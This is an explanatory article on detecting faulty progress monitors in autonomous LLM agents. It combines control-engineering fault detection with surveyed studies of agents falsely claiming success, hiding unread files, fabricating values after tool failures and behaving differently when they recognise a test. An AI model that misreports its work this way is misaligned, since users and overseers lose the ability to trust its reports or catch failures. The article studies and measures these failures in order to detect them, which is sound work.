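# Detecting a faulty progress monitor in an autonomous agent loop

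## The progress monitor and how it can fail

An autonomous agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or writing to a database. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again. This loop needs a progress monitor, a part that estimates how much of the task is done, to determine whether the agent should continue, retry a step or stop. When the agent itself makes this estimate, it is called a self-evaluation.

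A monitor can be wrong by reporting *false success*, a claim that the task is complete when the world state, meaning what is actually true in the database or on the disk, shows that it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that confirms a $686 refund when the database has no record of it, and several groups have found such claims common enough to measure. Engineers in process control and aviation have long faced a related problem, because their controllers rely on instruments that can fail and often keep producing plausible numbers when they do. The field of fault detection and isolation developed around that problem, and its basic terms apply to agents with little change.

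### One turn of the loop

A turn begins when the agent acts, usually by calling a tool. The tool returns a reading, such as a status code, a list of rows, a screenshot or the output of a test run. The monitor turns the readings so far into an estimate of progress, which may be a number (62 of 100 files) or a yes or no. A stop rule then uses the estimate to determine whether the loop continues, retries or stops. When the loop stops, the agent writes a report for the user.

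Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a complete loop of this type. The user types /goal followed by a completion condition. After each turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the harness starts another turn and gives the agent the reason as guidance. If it is "met" or "impossible", the harness ends the loop and records an achievement or a failure, respectively. The harness also halts the loop if the agent answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool.

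The user can add a limit to the condition, such as stopping after 20 turns. But this limit also depends on the monitor, because the agent reports its own progress against the limit and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether it has been reached. The monitor also influences what the agent does next through the reason attached to each verdict.

### World state, reading, estimate and report

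The everyday phrase "how the task is going" does not distinguish between the world state, the reading, the estimate and the report. An error can occur at each step from one to the next, and the remedy depends on the step where it occurred.

The step from world state to reading can fail when a tool's response does not match what the call changed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool call as (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action, r the response, and S and S′ the world state before and after. A tool is atomic if r ≡ (S → S′), meaning the response faithfully encodes the change. Many real services do not meet this standard. A timeout can expire after the server has done the work. A read soon after a write can reach a copy of the database that has not yet received the update. A compound operation can partly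 succeed while the service returns HTTP 200, the standard code for success. In all of these cases, the agent and the tool may each be working correctly, but the agent's picture of the world is wrong.

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) builds this separation into an experiment. Agents create issues and write reports in GitLab, a platform for hosting code. Every call passes through an executor, which records whether the operation ran, while the agent receives only the response after Gupta has injected a fault into it. In one condition, the agent receives a forged verification when no genuine check has taken place. Gupta scores the final files and issues separately from the procedure and the final message. In 318 of 1,879 runs, the agent left GitLab in the correct state but failed the full requirements, mostly because it had skipped required reads and returned no valid final message.

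The estimate can also be wrong when the reading is good. *RUIBench* (2026) studied coding agents that operate robots and found many false claims of completion. A fresh judge then looked at the final camera frames, which the agents had already received, and recognised 70.2% of the false claims by Claude Code and 80.9% of those by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so better cameras would not have fixed these cases. The agents also made most of the claims without looking at the scene again. Every action in a sequence can succeed while the task as a whole fails, and telling the agents which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed episodes ending in a completion claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

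Some agents never check whether their actions worked. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents carried stored experience that described an outdated way of using a tool. Among runs that wrote in the outdated way, 94 of 97 succeeded when the agent read back what it had written, and 183 of 184 failed when it did not. The agents chose whether to check, so the comparison is not a controlled trial, but it is hard to see how an agent could have repaired a silent error that it never looked for.

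In the last step, the agent turns its estimate into a report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that claimed to have reviewed a full set of files although their own context showed that they had left some unread. *MCAIR* (2026) defines this mismatch using two yes-or-no judgements. φ_exec is 1 if the observed run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, and φ_report is 1 if the final report claims completion. The report is unfaithful when φ_report is 1 and φ_exec is 0, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. Because this test compares the report with the observed run and not with the world, an agent that receives a false confirmation and repeats it in good faith passes the test but still commits false success.

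A progress estimate can also be too low. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated houses with only a first-person camera view and no signal that an action had worked. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%. When the agent also had to end with a correct report, their scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B often used up its steps without reporting anything. For example, an agent might turn on the lamp it was meant to turn on and then keep walking around the house.

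### What serves as the monitor in current agents

The simplest monitor is the agent's own judgement. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", and OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the text of the goal is both the starting prompt and the completion criterion. OpenAI advises users to name the commands or artifacts that prove progress, which gives the agent evidence to judge by. Without these, an agent may simply reread its work. Slides from a UT Austin course on coding agents describe an experiment by the software company LangChain, whose original agent reviewed its code without running it. LangChain kept the same model but changed the harness in several ways, including requiring a verification pass before the agent could declare itself finished. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from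 52.8 to 66.5, though the gain can't be attributed to the verification pass alone.

Other agents keep a ledger. In *Magentic-One* (2024), one agent directs a team of others and writes down facts, guesses and a plan. In each round it then answers five questions, including whether the request is fully satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself and whether the team is making progress. A counter records how long the team has stalled, and the directing agent makes a new plan if the stall lasts long enough. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes this design (Microsoft, 2026), and the sample code in its documentation caps a run at 10 rounds, 3 stalls and 2 resets.

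A language model fills in this kind of ledger from the conversation, so the entries are estimates rather than records. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a stricter ledger that excludes any number an agent reports. A task changes status only when the host software registers an event, and when a worker stops, the software checks its log for a successful attempt instead of querying the worker.

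A test is a program that reads some part of the world state. Claude Code, for example, can run a user's script after every turn. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* shows why tests are useful with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, which a query can check. A test covers only what its author thought to check. Mansoor and colleagues give the example of recording an invoice. A test that checks only whether the row exists will pass a half-written record, so it must also compare the invoice number and the amount.

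Finally, a separate model can act as evaluator, which removes one source of bias. In a 2026 engineering post on long-running applications, Anthropic reports that agents asked to grade their own work tend to praise it confidently even when it is plainly mediocre, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work. However, a separate evaluator may still depend on the agent for its evidence. The evaluator behind Claude Code's /goal command cannot run commands or open files, so it judges only what the agent has brought into the conversation. The evaluator in Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, a similar feature of the Hermes agent, checks the agent's last response.

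Anthropic's application-building harness went further and gave the evaluator a browser, which it used to click through the running program and test the state of the database. Early versions of the evaluator found real bugs but judged them unimportant and approved the work. Several rounds of prompt changes made the evaluator stricter, but some bugs still got past it.

### Sensors and their faults

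Control engineering starts from the fact that a controller never has the state of a system, only readings of it. Doostmohammadian, Shamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems*, give the standard linear form:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + ν(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + μ(t)

Here x is the state, u is the actions, y is the readings, and ν and μ are random noise. The matrix A describes how the state evolves, B how actions change it, and C which parts of the state appear in the readings. A system is observable if a finite run of readings determines the state. If a system is not observable, two different states can produce the same readings, and no monitor can tell them apart.

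A sensor is anything that supplies a reading, such as a thermometer in a building or a tool response, test result or directory listing in an agent loop. A component has a fault when it departs from its normal behaviour. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but sending wrong data. Four standard types of fault have close counterparts in agent loops. In the table, x is the true value and y is the reading.

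| Fault | Reading | Example in an agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | y = s, whatever x is | A cached status page shows "240 files remaining" long after the number has changed |
| Constant offset | y = x + b | A script counts the header line as a record, so each file seems to hold one record too many |
| Slow drift | y = x + d(t), with d growing over time | A tally counts every repeated upload as new and pulls steadily ahead of the number of distinct files |
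| Dropout | no y arrives | A request times out and the agent never receives the response |

A stuck value may lie well inside the normal range, as *Tureis* points out, so a check for impossible numbers will miss it. An offset can be left over from an earlier drift, according to *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), a study of sensors on structures. Similarly, a software agent that resumes yesterday's job with its inflated tally may start with a fixed error whose cause is no longer visible.

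Dropout can go unnoticed because a language model can make up the missing number, even though a missing number should be the easiest fault to notice. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents answered dishonestly after 10–25% of tool failures, with the rate varying by prompt. Some stated a value they had never received, and others made up an excuse for not giving one. What mattered most was whether the tool's response openly signalled the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state the agent could report cut the dishonest answers by an order of magnitude.

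The monitor can also fail to produce a usable verdict. In OpenHands, an open-source agent toolkit, the harness treats the task as incomplete if it cannot parse the judge's verdict. This default causes some unnecessary work, but the opposite default would end the run and report success without a verdict to support it.

Engineers find faults using a residual, a signal that stays near zero while everything works and moves away from zero when something fails. When an agent copies files, for example, one residual is the number of files the copying tool reports having copied minus the number that appear in a listing of the destination. *Detection* means establishing from the residual that something is faulty, and *isolation* means establishing which component is faulty. In this example, the residual alone isn't enough for isolation, because the tool may have miscounted, the listing may be out of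 date, or the destination may have rejected some files. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing is faulty, for instance because the agent listed the destination just before the last file arrived. Lowering the alarm threshold catches smaller faults but produces more false alarms.

### Why a fault does more harm inside the loop

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) corrupts the inputs of forecasting models with noise, drift, stuck readings and missing data, but its scoring excludes closed-loop effects. This is reasonable for forecasting, because a bad input produces a bad forecast without affecting the underlying process, whereas in a control loop the reading changes the process.

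A thermostat shows how a faulty sensor's effects differ inside and outside a control loop. Suppose the target is 20 degrees and the sensor reads 5 degrees high. The heater runs until the reading reaches 20, so the room settles at 15 degrees while the display shows 20. If the same sensor only monitors a room that a sound thermostat keeps at 20, it shows 25, which looks odd, and the room stays warm. Inside the loop, the controller removes the error from the display, where someone might have noticed it, by keeping the room 5 degrees too cold. A better controller would only hold the room at 15 more steadily. The fault shows up outside the loop, in a second thermometer's reading or a fuel bill too small for a room at 20 degrees.

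Agents that work towards a count behave the same way. An agent that must write 500 records to a file, but counts the header line as a record, stops after 499 and reports 500.

Random errors do damage because of the stop rule. Suppose a task is impossible, and the agent retries it until a check passes. Each try has an independent 5% chance of a false pass. That error rate is respectable for a single check, but the loop continues after every correct rejection and stops at the first false pass. The chance of at least one false pass in k tries is 1 − 0.95^k, the same arithmetic that Anthropic's guide to evaluations uses for the chance of at least one correct solution in k attempts. For 10 tries, the chance is 40%. With a limit of 50 tries, 92% of runs end in false success, and about half of all runs have done so by the fourteenth try.

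False passes matter even when the task is possible. If each try has a 10% chance of real success, and the check passes all good work but also 5% of failed tries, then 14.5% of tries pass. That total includes 4.5% that are false passes (5% of the 90% that fail), so nearly a third of the runs that stop on a pass stop on a false one.

This example relies largely on the assumption that the tries are independent. If a fixed test receives the same wrong output fifty times, it returns the same verdict each time, so the retries add no risk. But when each rejection comes with a reason, as it does in Claude Code, the agent may revise its output towards whatever the check accepts, and the chance of a false pass may rise from one try to the next. Training a model on a faulty monitor's verdicts likewise pushes its outputs towards whatever the monitor accepts, over many runs.

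A monitor that underestimates progress causes a different kind of damage, because the agent may repeat a step that already succeeded. Mansoor and colleagues note that if a payment goes through but the response is lost, a retry pays twice. They recommend checking the world state before retrying. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that faults in industrial plants, such as sensor bias, can spread quickly and move the whole operation away from its normal regime. In their framework, a language model proposes recovery actions and an external validator checks each one before the plant carries it out. After a fixed number of rejected proposals, an engineered safety fallback takes control. Such a limit caps the number of chances for a false pass, but it doesn't make any single check more accurate.

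### Ten thousand records

One example illustrates the fault detection methods from here on. An agent has to move 10,000 records from one database table to another in 100 batches of 100. The first 40 batches arrive complete. From batch 41 on, the target table silently drops 5 records from each batch but still acknowledges all 100. The monitor measures progress by adding up the acknowledgements.

| After batch | Monitor's count | Records in the target | Gap |
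|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 41 | 4,100 | 4,095 | 5 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 5,900 | 100 |
| 80 | 8,000 | 7,800 | 200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,700 | 300 |

The run ends with a reported total of 10,000 and a true total of 9,700, because each acknowledgement from batch 41 onwards overstates the count by 5 and these errors add up. This failure is realistic. Partial success behind a response that shows no error is one of the four failure modes in Mansoor and colleagues' taxonomy, and *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark that scores agents on the state of their environment, found missing, incomplete or misrouted writes in 95.4% of the runs that did not pass.

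No monitor, however intelligent, could detect the loss from the acknowledgements alone. Suppose the state consists of the number of records acknowledged and the number stored. Neither affects the other, so A is the identity matrix, and a monitor that sees only acknowledgements has C = [1 0]. A system with two state variables is observable if the matrix made by stacking C on top of CA has rank 2, meaning that its rows carry two independent pieces of information. Here both rows are [1 0], so the rank is 1, and the number of stored records never affects the readings.

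The example therefore includes a second sensor, which separately measures how many rows the target table gained during each batch. This sensor is noisy because other programs also add and delete rows in the table. Its errors, measured against the number of records the agent actually added, are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the readings fall within 10 rows of the number the agent added.

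The residual for each batch is the 100 acknowledged records minus this reading. It averages 0 up to batch 40 and 5 from batch 41 onwards, with a scatter of 10 throughout. The shift is half the scatter, so a reading of 95 rows is not unusual even when the whole batch arrived.

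## How often agents report success that did not happen

The migration agent finishes by reporting 10,000 records when the table holds 9,700. In 2026, several research groups measured how often real agents falsely report success. Their figures range from 6% of all runs on one benchmark to 70% for one model on another, because the agents had different tasks and the researchers counted different things.

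### The rates and their denominators

Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* has the largest sample, with 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. An agent handles requests such as flight changes and refunds for a simulated customer, and a program then compares the final state of the environment with the state the task requires. Agents built on eight models failed 1,730 of these runs.

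Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A message counted as a false success if it had a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been processed" and no phrase such as "I cannot". The reverse counted as an honest failure, and a message with both or neither was ambiguous. By this rule, 616 failures (35.6%) were false successes. A human check of 200 failures agreed with the rule on 91.5% of them. The rule can't distinguish a refund that never happened from one that went to the wrong card. Both mislead the customer, but in the second case the agent's sentence about the refund is true.

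False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which might discourage or expose a false claim. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain in the benchmark where the customer can do this, it had only 15 false successes, and it differs from the rest in other ways too.

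The share of failures that were false successes varied as much between models as between domains. It was lowest for GPT-5.2, at 13%, and was 30–35% for the two Claude models. It was highest, at 79%, for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In its false successes, this model tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

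Advani repeated the measurement on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated shopping, payment and music apps. These agents end by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so no one has to interpret prose to tell which they reported. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, and Advani left them out. The other two designs had 1,879 failed runs that ended with a status, and in 1,425 of these (75.8%) the agent wrote "success". The share was higher on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%).

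These percentages are shares of failures, but someone who receives a claim of success needs to know what share of such claims are false. The two AppWorld designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 71% of those claims were false. On tau2-bench the figure is about 7%, assuming every successful run also ended with a claim of success. Much of the difference comes from how often the agents failed, because an agent that fails more tasks makes more false claims even if it admits the same proportion of its failures.

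*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, published in September 2026, tests the narrower claim that the agent has looked at everything it was asked to review. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, gives a coding agent between 100 and 519 files and asks for a one-page brief, for example on the security of a billing service. A file counted as touched if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models.

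The prompt asked agents to report how they had scoped the review. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete. In another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in the remaining fifth it admitted the gap. The researchers call the first two outcomes misleading. Their combined share of a model's incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Counting only explicit false claims would miss most of Grok-4.6's misleading reports, because it made such claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews but left the gap out in 65.9%.

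Because benchmarks may not resemble ordinary work, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. One author compared the claims in each report with the records of what the agent had done, and another verified the results. They found that 162 reports (37.2%) had at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 57 of these had three or more such claims. The rate may be different in company codebases, since the developers had all chosen to log their sessions in public repositories.

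Chen and colleagues ran 20 models on 1,000 episodes in simulated houses where finishing a task is separate from declaring it finished. The final report contradicted the world state in 69.9% of episodes for Claude Sonnet 4, 54.0% for GPT-5.4 and 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. InternVL3.5-38B mostly failed by not reporting at all, which happened in 66.1% of its episodes. The gap between the share of tasks finished and the share finished with a correct report can hide these differences. It was only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, because that model reached the goal in just a quarter of episodes and so had few successes to misreport.

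| Source | Sample | What counts as false | Share of all runs or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (tau2-bench) | 9,876 runs | Wording of success after a failed task | 6.2% |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | 1,140 runs | Explicit claim of a complete review with a file untouched | 35.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports | At least one claim that the records contradict or do not support | 37.2% |
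| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 episodes per model | Final report that contradicts the world state | 24.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 69.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) |

### Evidence never gathered and evidence misread

Some false reports are wrong because the agent never collected the evidence. In OverclaimBench, agents left files unread, but not for lack of room in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The largest set of files fills 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, and the other sets fill 27% or less.

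The researchers had planted defects in the files to measure how gaps in a review affected what it found. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tools' output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. When agents falsely claimed that a review was complete, they missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% when they had touched every file. When they admitted a gap, they missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that some files still needed checking.

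Agents that read more leave fewer gaps, but they are no more open about the gaps that remain. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade subagents, which are helper agents that each take on part of the work. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reviews still fell from 46% to about 30% of all runs, so a user would be better off with the subagents.

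Other errors occur after the agent has read the evidence. When the OverclaimBench researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, some runs restated the step in its correct form and then approved the proof. Their reports also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that did not. The researchers suggest, but have not established, that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text.

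Many agents in real projects gathered sound evidence for something narrower than what they claimed. To study the types of error, Yang and colleagues separately collected 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then corrected or admitted were wrong. Of these, 69.3% overstated the task's success, 13.3% misreported an action, quantity or check result, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version. Some claims fell into more than one category.

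One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different repository from the one the user's pull request tracked. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. A third tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The tests and the health check had really passed, so a monitor that checked only for passing results would have accepted all three reports.

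Every claim in this collection came from a user's challenge, so the percentages describe only errors that users noticed. Unnoticed errors may be distributed differently. Resolving the noticed errors took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

In the simulated houses, it is harder to separate missing evidence from misread evidence. Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success came at zero progress, when the agent had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object. The agent may have misjudged what it saw, or it may have used the report as a default way to end the episode, whatever the camera showed. Chen and colleagues note that their test cannot distinguish these explanations. They would need different remedies, because better vision would not help an agent that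 ignores the scene when it decides to stop.

To test whether information about failed actions would help, the researchers had the software tell the agent after each action whether its target was out of reach and whether something blocked its path. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro's task completion rate rose by 13.9 percentage points, and the share of tasks it both finished and reported correctly rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but the share of tasks it both finished and reported correctly rose by only 0.9 points. It used more steps per episode and more often ran out of steps before reporting.

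None of these studies establishes whether an agent represented its claim as false when it made it. OverclaimBench avoids the question by comparing the report with what appeared in the agent's context. Its researchers suspect, but did not test, that training rewards reports that look complete because graders often cannot tell a finished task from a convincing summary. Yang and colleagues set aside another 56 challenged claims because the surviving records did not establish the state of the work.

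### What the laboratories report

Developers test their models for false completion claims and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe their pre-release evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Its executive summary says the model is less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed tasks, but gives no rate. It also says the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often complies when a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) asks for a false statement that seems to do little harm.

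Digital Applied (2026), a secondhand source commenting on the June system card, gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for the preceding model, Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 produced a misleading report in 40% of all its runs and in three-quarters of its incomplete reviews. Both results can be right, because summarising code and reviewing hundreds of files are different tasks. A low rate on the first gives little assurance about the second.

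According to the OverclaimBench paper, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. The paper also says that OpenAI had earlier trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

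That caution is needed partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a reading of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether honesty scores from such audits are higher or lower than they would be in ordinary use.

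Newer models have superseded several of those studied. The AppWorld agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Anthropic has since released two successors to Fable 5, the later on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI has followed GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra. Current rates may be lower, but the published figures for the older models do not show by how much.

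### A second reader is not a second measurement

An obvious safeguard is to have another language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on a sample of the tau2-bench runs and scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a judge gives each run a suspicion score s, then

AUROC = P(s for a false success > s for a true success) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

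where one run is drawn at random from each group. A score of 1 means that the judge ranks every false success as more suspicious than every true one. Tossing a coin scores 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means that the ranking runs the wrong way.

The highest score any judge reached under any of five prompts was 0.640, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message left in, the same judge scored 0.576. GPT-4o stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. The judges were responding to tone; when Advani compared failed runs with each other, three of the judges rated runs that ended in confident wording 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended in an admission. Giving the judges the full specification of the task, including the expected actions, did not raise the highest score, so not knowing what the customer wanted does not explain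 the low scores.

Advani got better results with much simpler programs, classifiers trained on how often words and pairs of words occurred in the text. On tasks that had not appeared in training, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, and a small neural language model trained for the same purpose did no better. Since wording also determined the labels, the classifiers might merely have learned the labelling rule. In a separate comparison, however, a classifier trained on whole conversations scored 0.932, and removing the closing message lowered this only to 0.924, which suggests that the rest of the conversation also contains useful evidence.

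The AppWorld figures, 0.95 for the classifier and at most 0.54 for the judges, are less informative than they look. They measure how well each method separates false successes from admitted failures. Every run in the comparison had failed, so a perfect judge of task completion would label them all failures and score about 0.5. The classifier uses the agent's calls to predict whether the agent claimed success, which an operator can already read in the status field. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 do show a weakness, because it tended to rate false successes as more likely to have succeeded than admitted failures.

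A company might be able to pay people to review one conversation in ten. At that rate, the tau2-bench classifier had a recall of 72% (the share of all false successes that the review finds) and a precision of 50% (the share of reviewed conversations that are false successes). The best judge had a recall of 13% and a precision of 58%.

These pairs are not directly comparable because they imply different rates of false success, about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing one run in ten can find at most 22% of them. It is fairer to compare each method with picking runs at random. The classifier's selections were about seven times as likely as a random run to be false successes, and the judge's only 1.3 times as likely. The classifier was clearly better at choosing what to review, though half of its alarms were false.

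The classifier's performance also depended on familiar vocabulary. When trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain brought the simplest version's score back up to between 0.79 and 0.83.

In a last test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures to announce success confidently, leaving the tool calls and world state unchanged. This change in wording alone flipped the classifier's verdict in 10 of the 50 cases (20%). It also flipped each of two judges' verdicts in 11 of the 45 cases they assessed (24%). For the classifier, a flip meant that its estimated probability of false success rose above one half, which is arguably correct, since the run now ends in a false claim.

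Another model that reads the agent's transcript can only form a new estimate from the readings the agent already had. In the notation used earlier for the readings, y = C x + μ, it adds no row to C. Another thermometer or a database query can add a row, and with it new information about the state.

A new estimate can still be useful when the first one was careless. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the records of the agent's work. On 2,356 claims, it found 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model had the same records but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the judge checks the report, and Advani's poor results do not apply to every judge.

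However, the human annotators who supplied the correct answers for this test worked from the same records, and the scoring left out claims that the records could not settle. In the migration example, the records show 100 acknowledgements of 100 records each, so both the checker and the annotators would have judged the report of 10,000 to be faithful.

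## Checking the report against quantities it must agree with

Evidence of the 300 missing records has to come from outside the migration agent's transcript, but it doesn't have to come from a duplicate of the failed sensor. Engineers often use *analytic redundancy*, which means checking one reading against others using a known relation between the different quantities. In a 2005 refinery accident, every instrument for measuring the level of liquid in a tower had failed, but the flow readings on the operator's screens were enough to show that the level reading was wrong.

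### The tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The tower was 170 feet tall, and the startup procedure called for about 6.5 feet of liquid at the bottom. The crew unknowingly filled it to the top. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

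The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs what the instruments showed. A transmitter measured the level only within the bottom 9 feet. It inferred the level from the buoyancy of a body hanging in the liquid, and it was calibrated for the wrong liquid density, probably because its data sheet was out of date. Once liquid covered the body, further filling could not raise the reading, and heating lowered it by making the liquid less dense. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. The sight glass was too dirty to read.

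The control system also displayed the flows. At 10:10 a.m. it showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. If both figures were right, the tower was gaining 15,900 barrels a day. A barrel is 5.61 cubic feet, and a tower with an inside diameter of 12.5 feet has a cross-section of 122.7 square feet, so the level should have been rising by

15,900 × 5.61 / (24 × 122.7) ≈ 30.3 feet per hour.

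The table compares this rate with the displayed level, assuming that the flows stayed constant from the restart at 9:51.

| Time | Displayed level | Level implied by the displayed flows | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:51 a.m. | 8.85 ft | 8.85 ft (starting value) | about 13 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 ft | 52 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 ft | 69 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 ft | 95 ft | 140 ft |

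Within ten minutes of the restart, the flows implied a rise of 5 feet, the transmitter's full measuring range. Meanwhile, the displayed reading slowly fell.

The operator thought the level was falling because liquid was moving into the surrounding pipes and equipment, as it had in past startups. A balance of the flows in and out shows how much liquid that explanation had to account for. By 11:16, the displayed flows had left about 39,000 gallons in the unit, but the night crew had already filled the pipes and heat exchangers.

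The balance works even though one of its inputs was false. The display showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower, but the operator had shut the outlet valve, and the Board concluded that probably nothing was flowing out. This error was too small to hide the rise in level from a feed of 20,000 barrels a day. With no outflow and a starting level of 13.3 feet, the same calculation gives 67 feet at 11:16, in line with the Board's figure.

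Nobody did this calculation during the startup. The written procedure did not require a balance or explain how to calculate one, and the control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens. After a similar accident at a refinery in Milford Haven in 1994, Britain's Health and Safety Executive had recommended that control systems display balance summaries where appropriate.

### From a balance to a parity relation

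The balance is a simple case of a general method. Take the linear model used earlier for sensors, without the noise:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

Suppose a monitor keeps the last p + 1 readings, from y(k−p) to y(k). Applying the model repeatedly expresses each reading in terms of the state at the start of the window and the actions since then:

y(k−p+i) = C Aⁱ x(k−p) + Σⱼ C Aⁱ⁻ʲ⁻¹ B u(k−p+j), with j running from 0 to i−1.

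The monitor knows the actions, so it can calculate the sum and subtract it. This leaves C Aⁱ x(k−p), which still contains the unknown state. To remove the state, stack the matrices C, CA, …, CAᵖ on top of each other, call the result O, and look for a vector of weights w such that

w′O = 0.

The set of all such vectors is the *parity space*. If wᵢ is the part of w that applies to the i-th reading in the window, each vector gives a parity check:

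r(k) = Σᵢ wᵢ′ [y(k−p+i) − Σⱼ C Aⁱ⁻ʲ⁻¹ B u(k−p+j)]

In normal operation, r(k) is zero regardless of the state, so it can serve as a residual. With m readings at each time step, there are (p+1)m − rank(O) independent checks of this kind.

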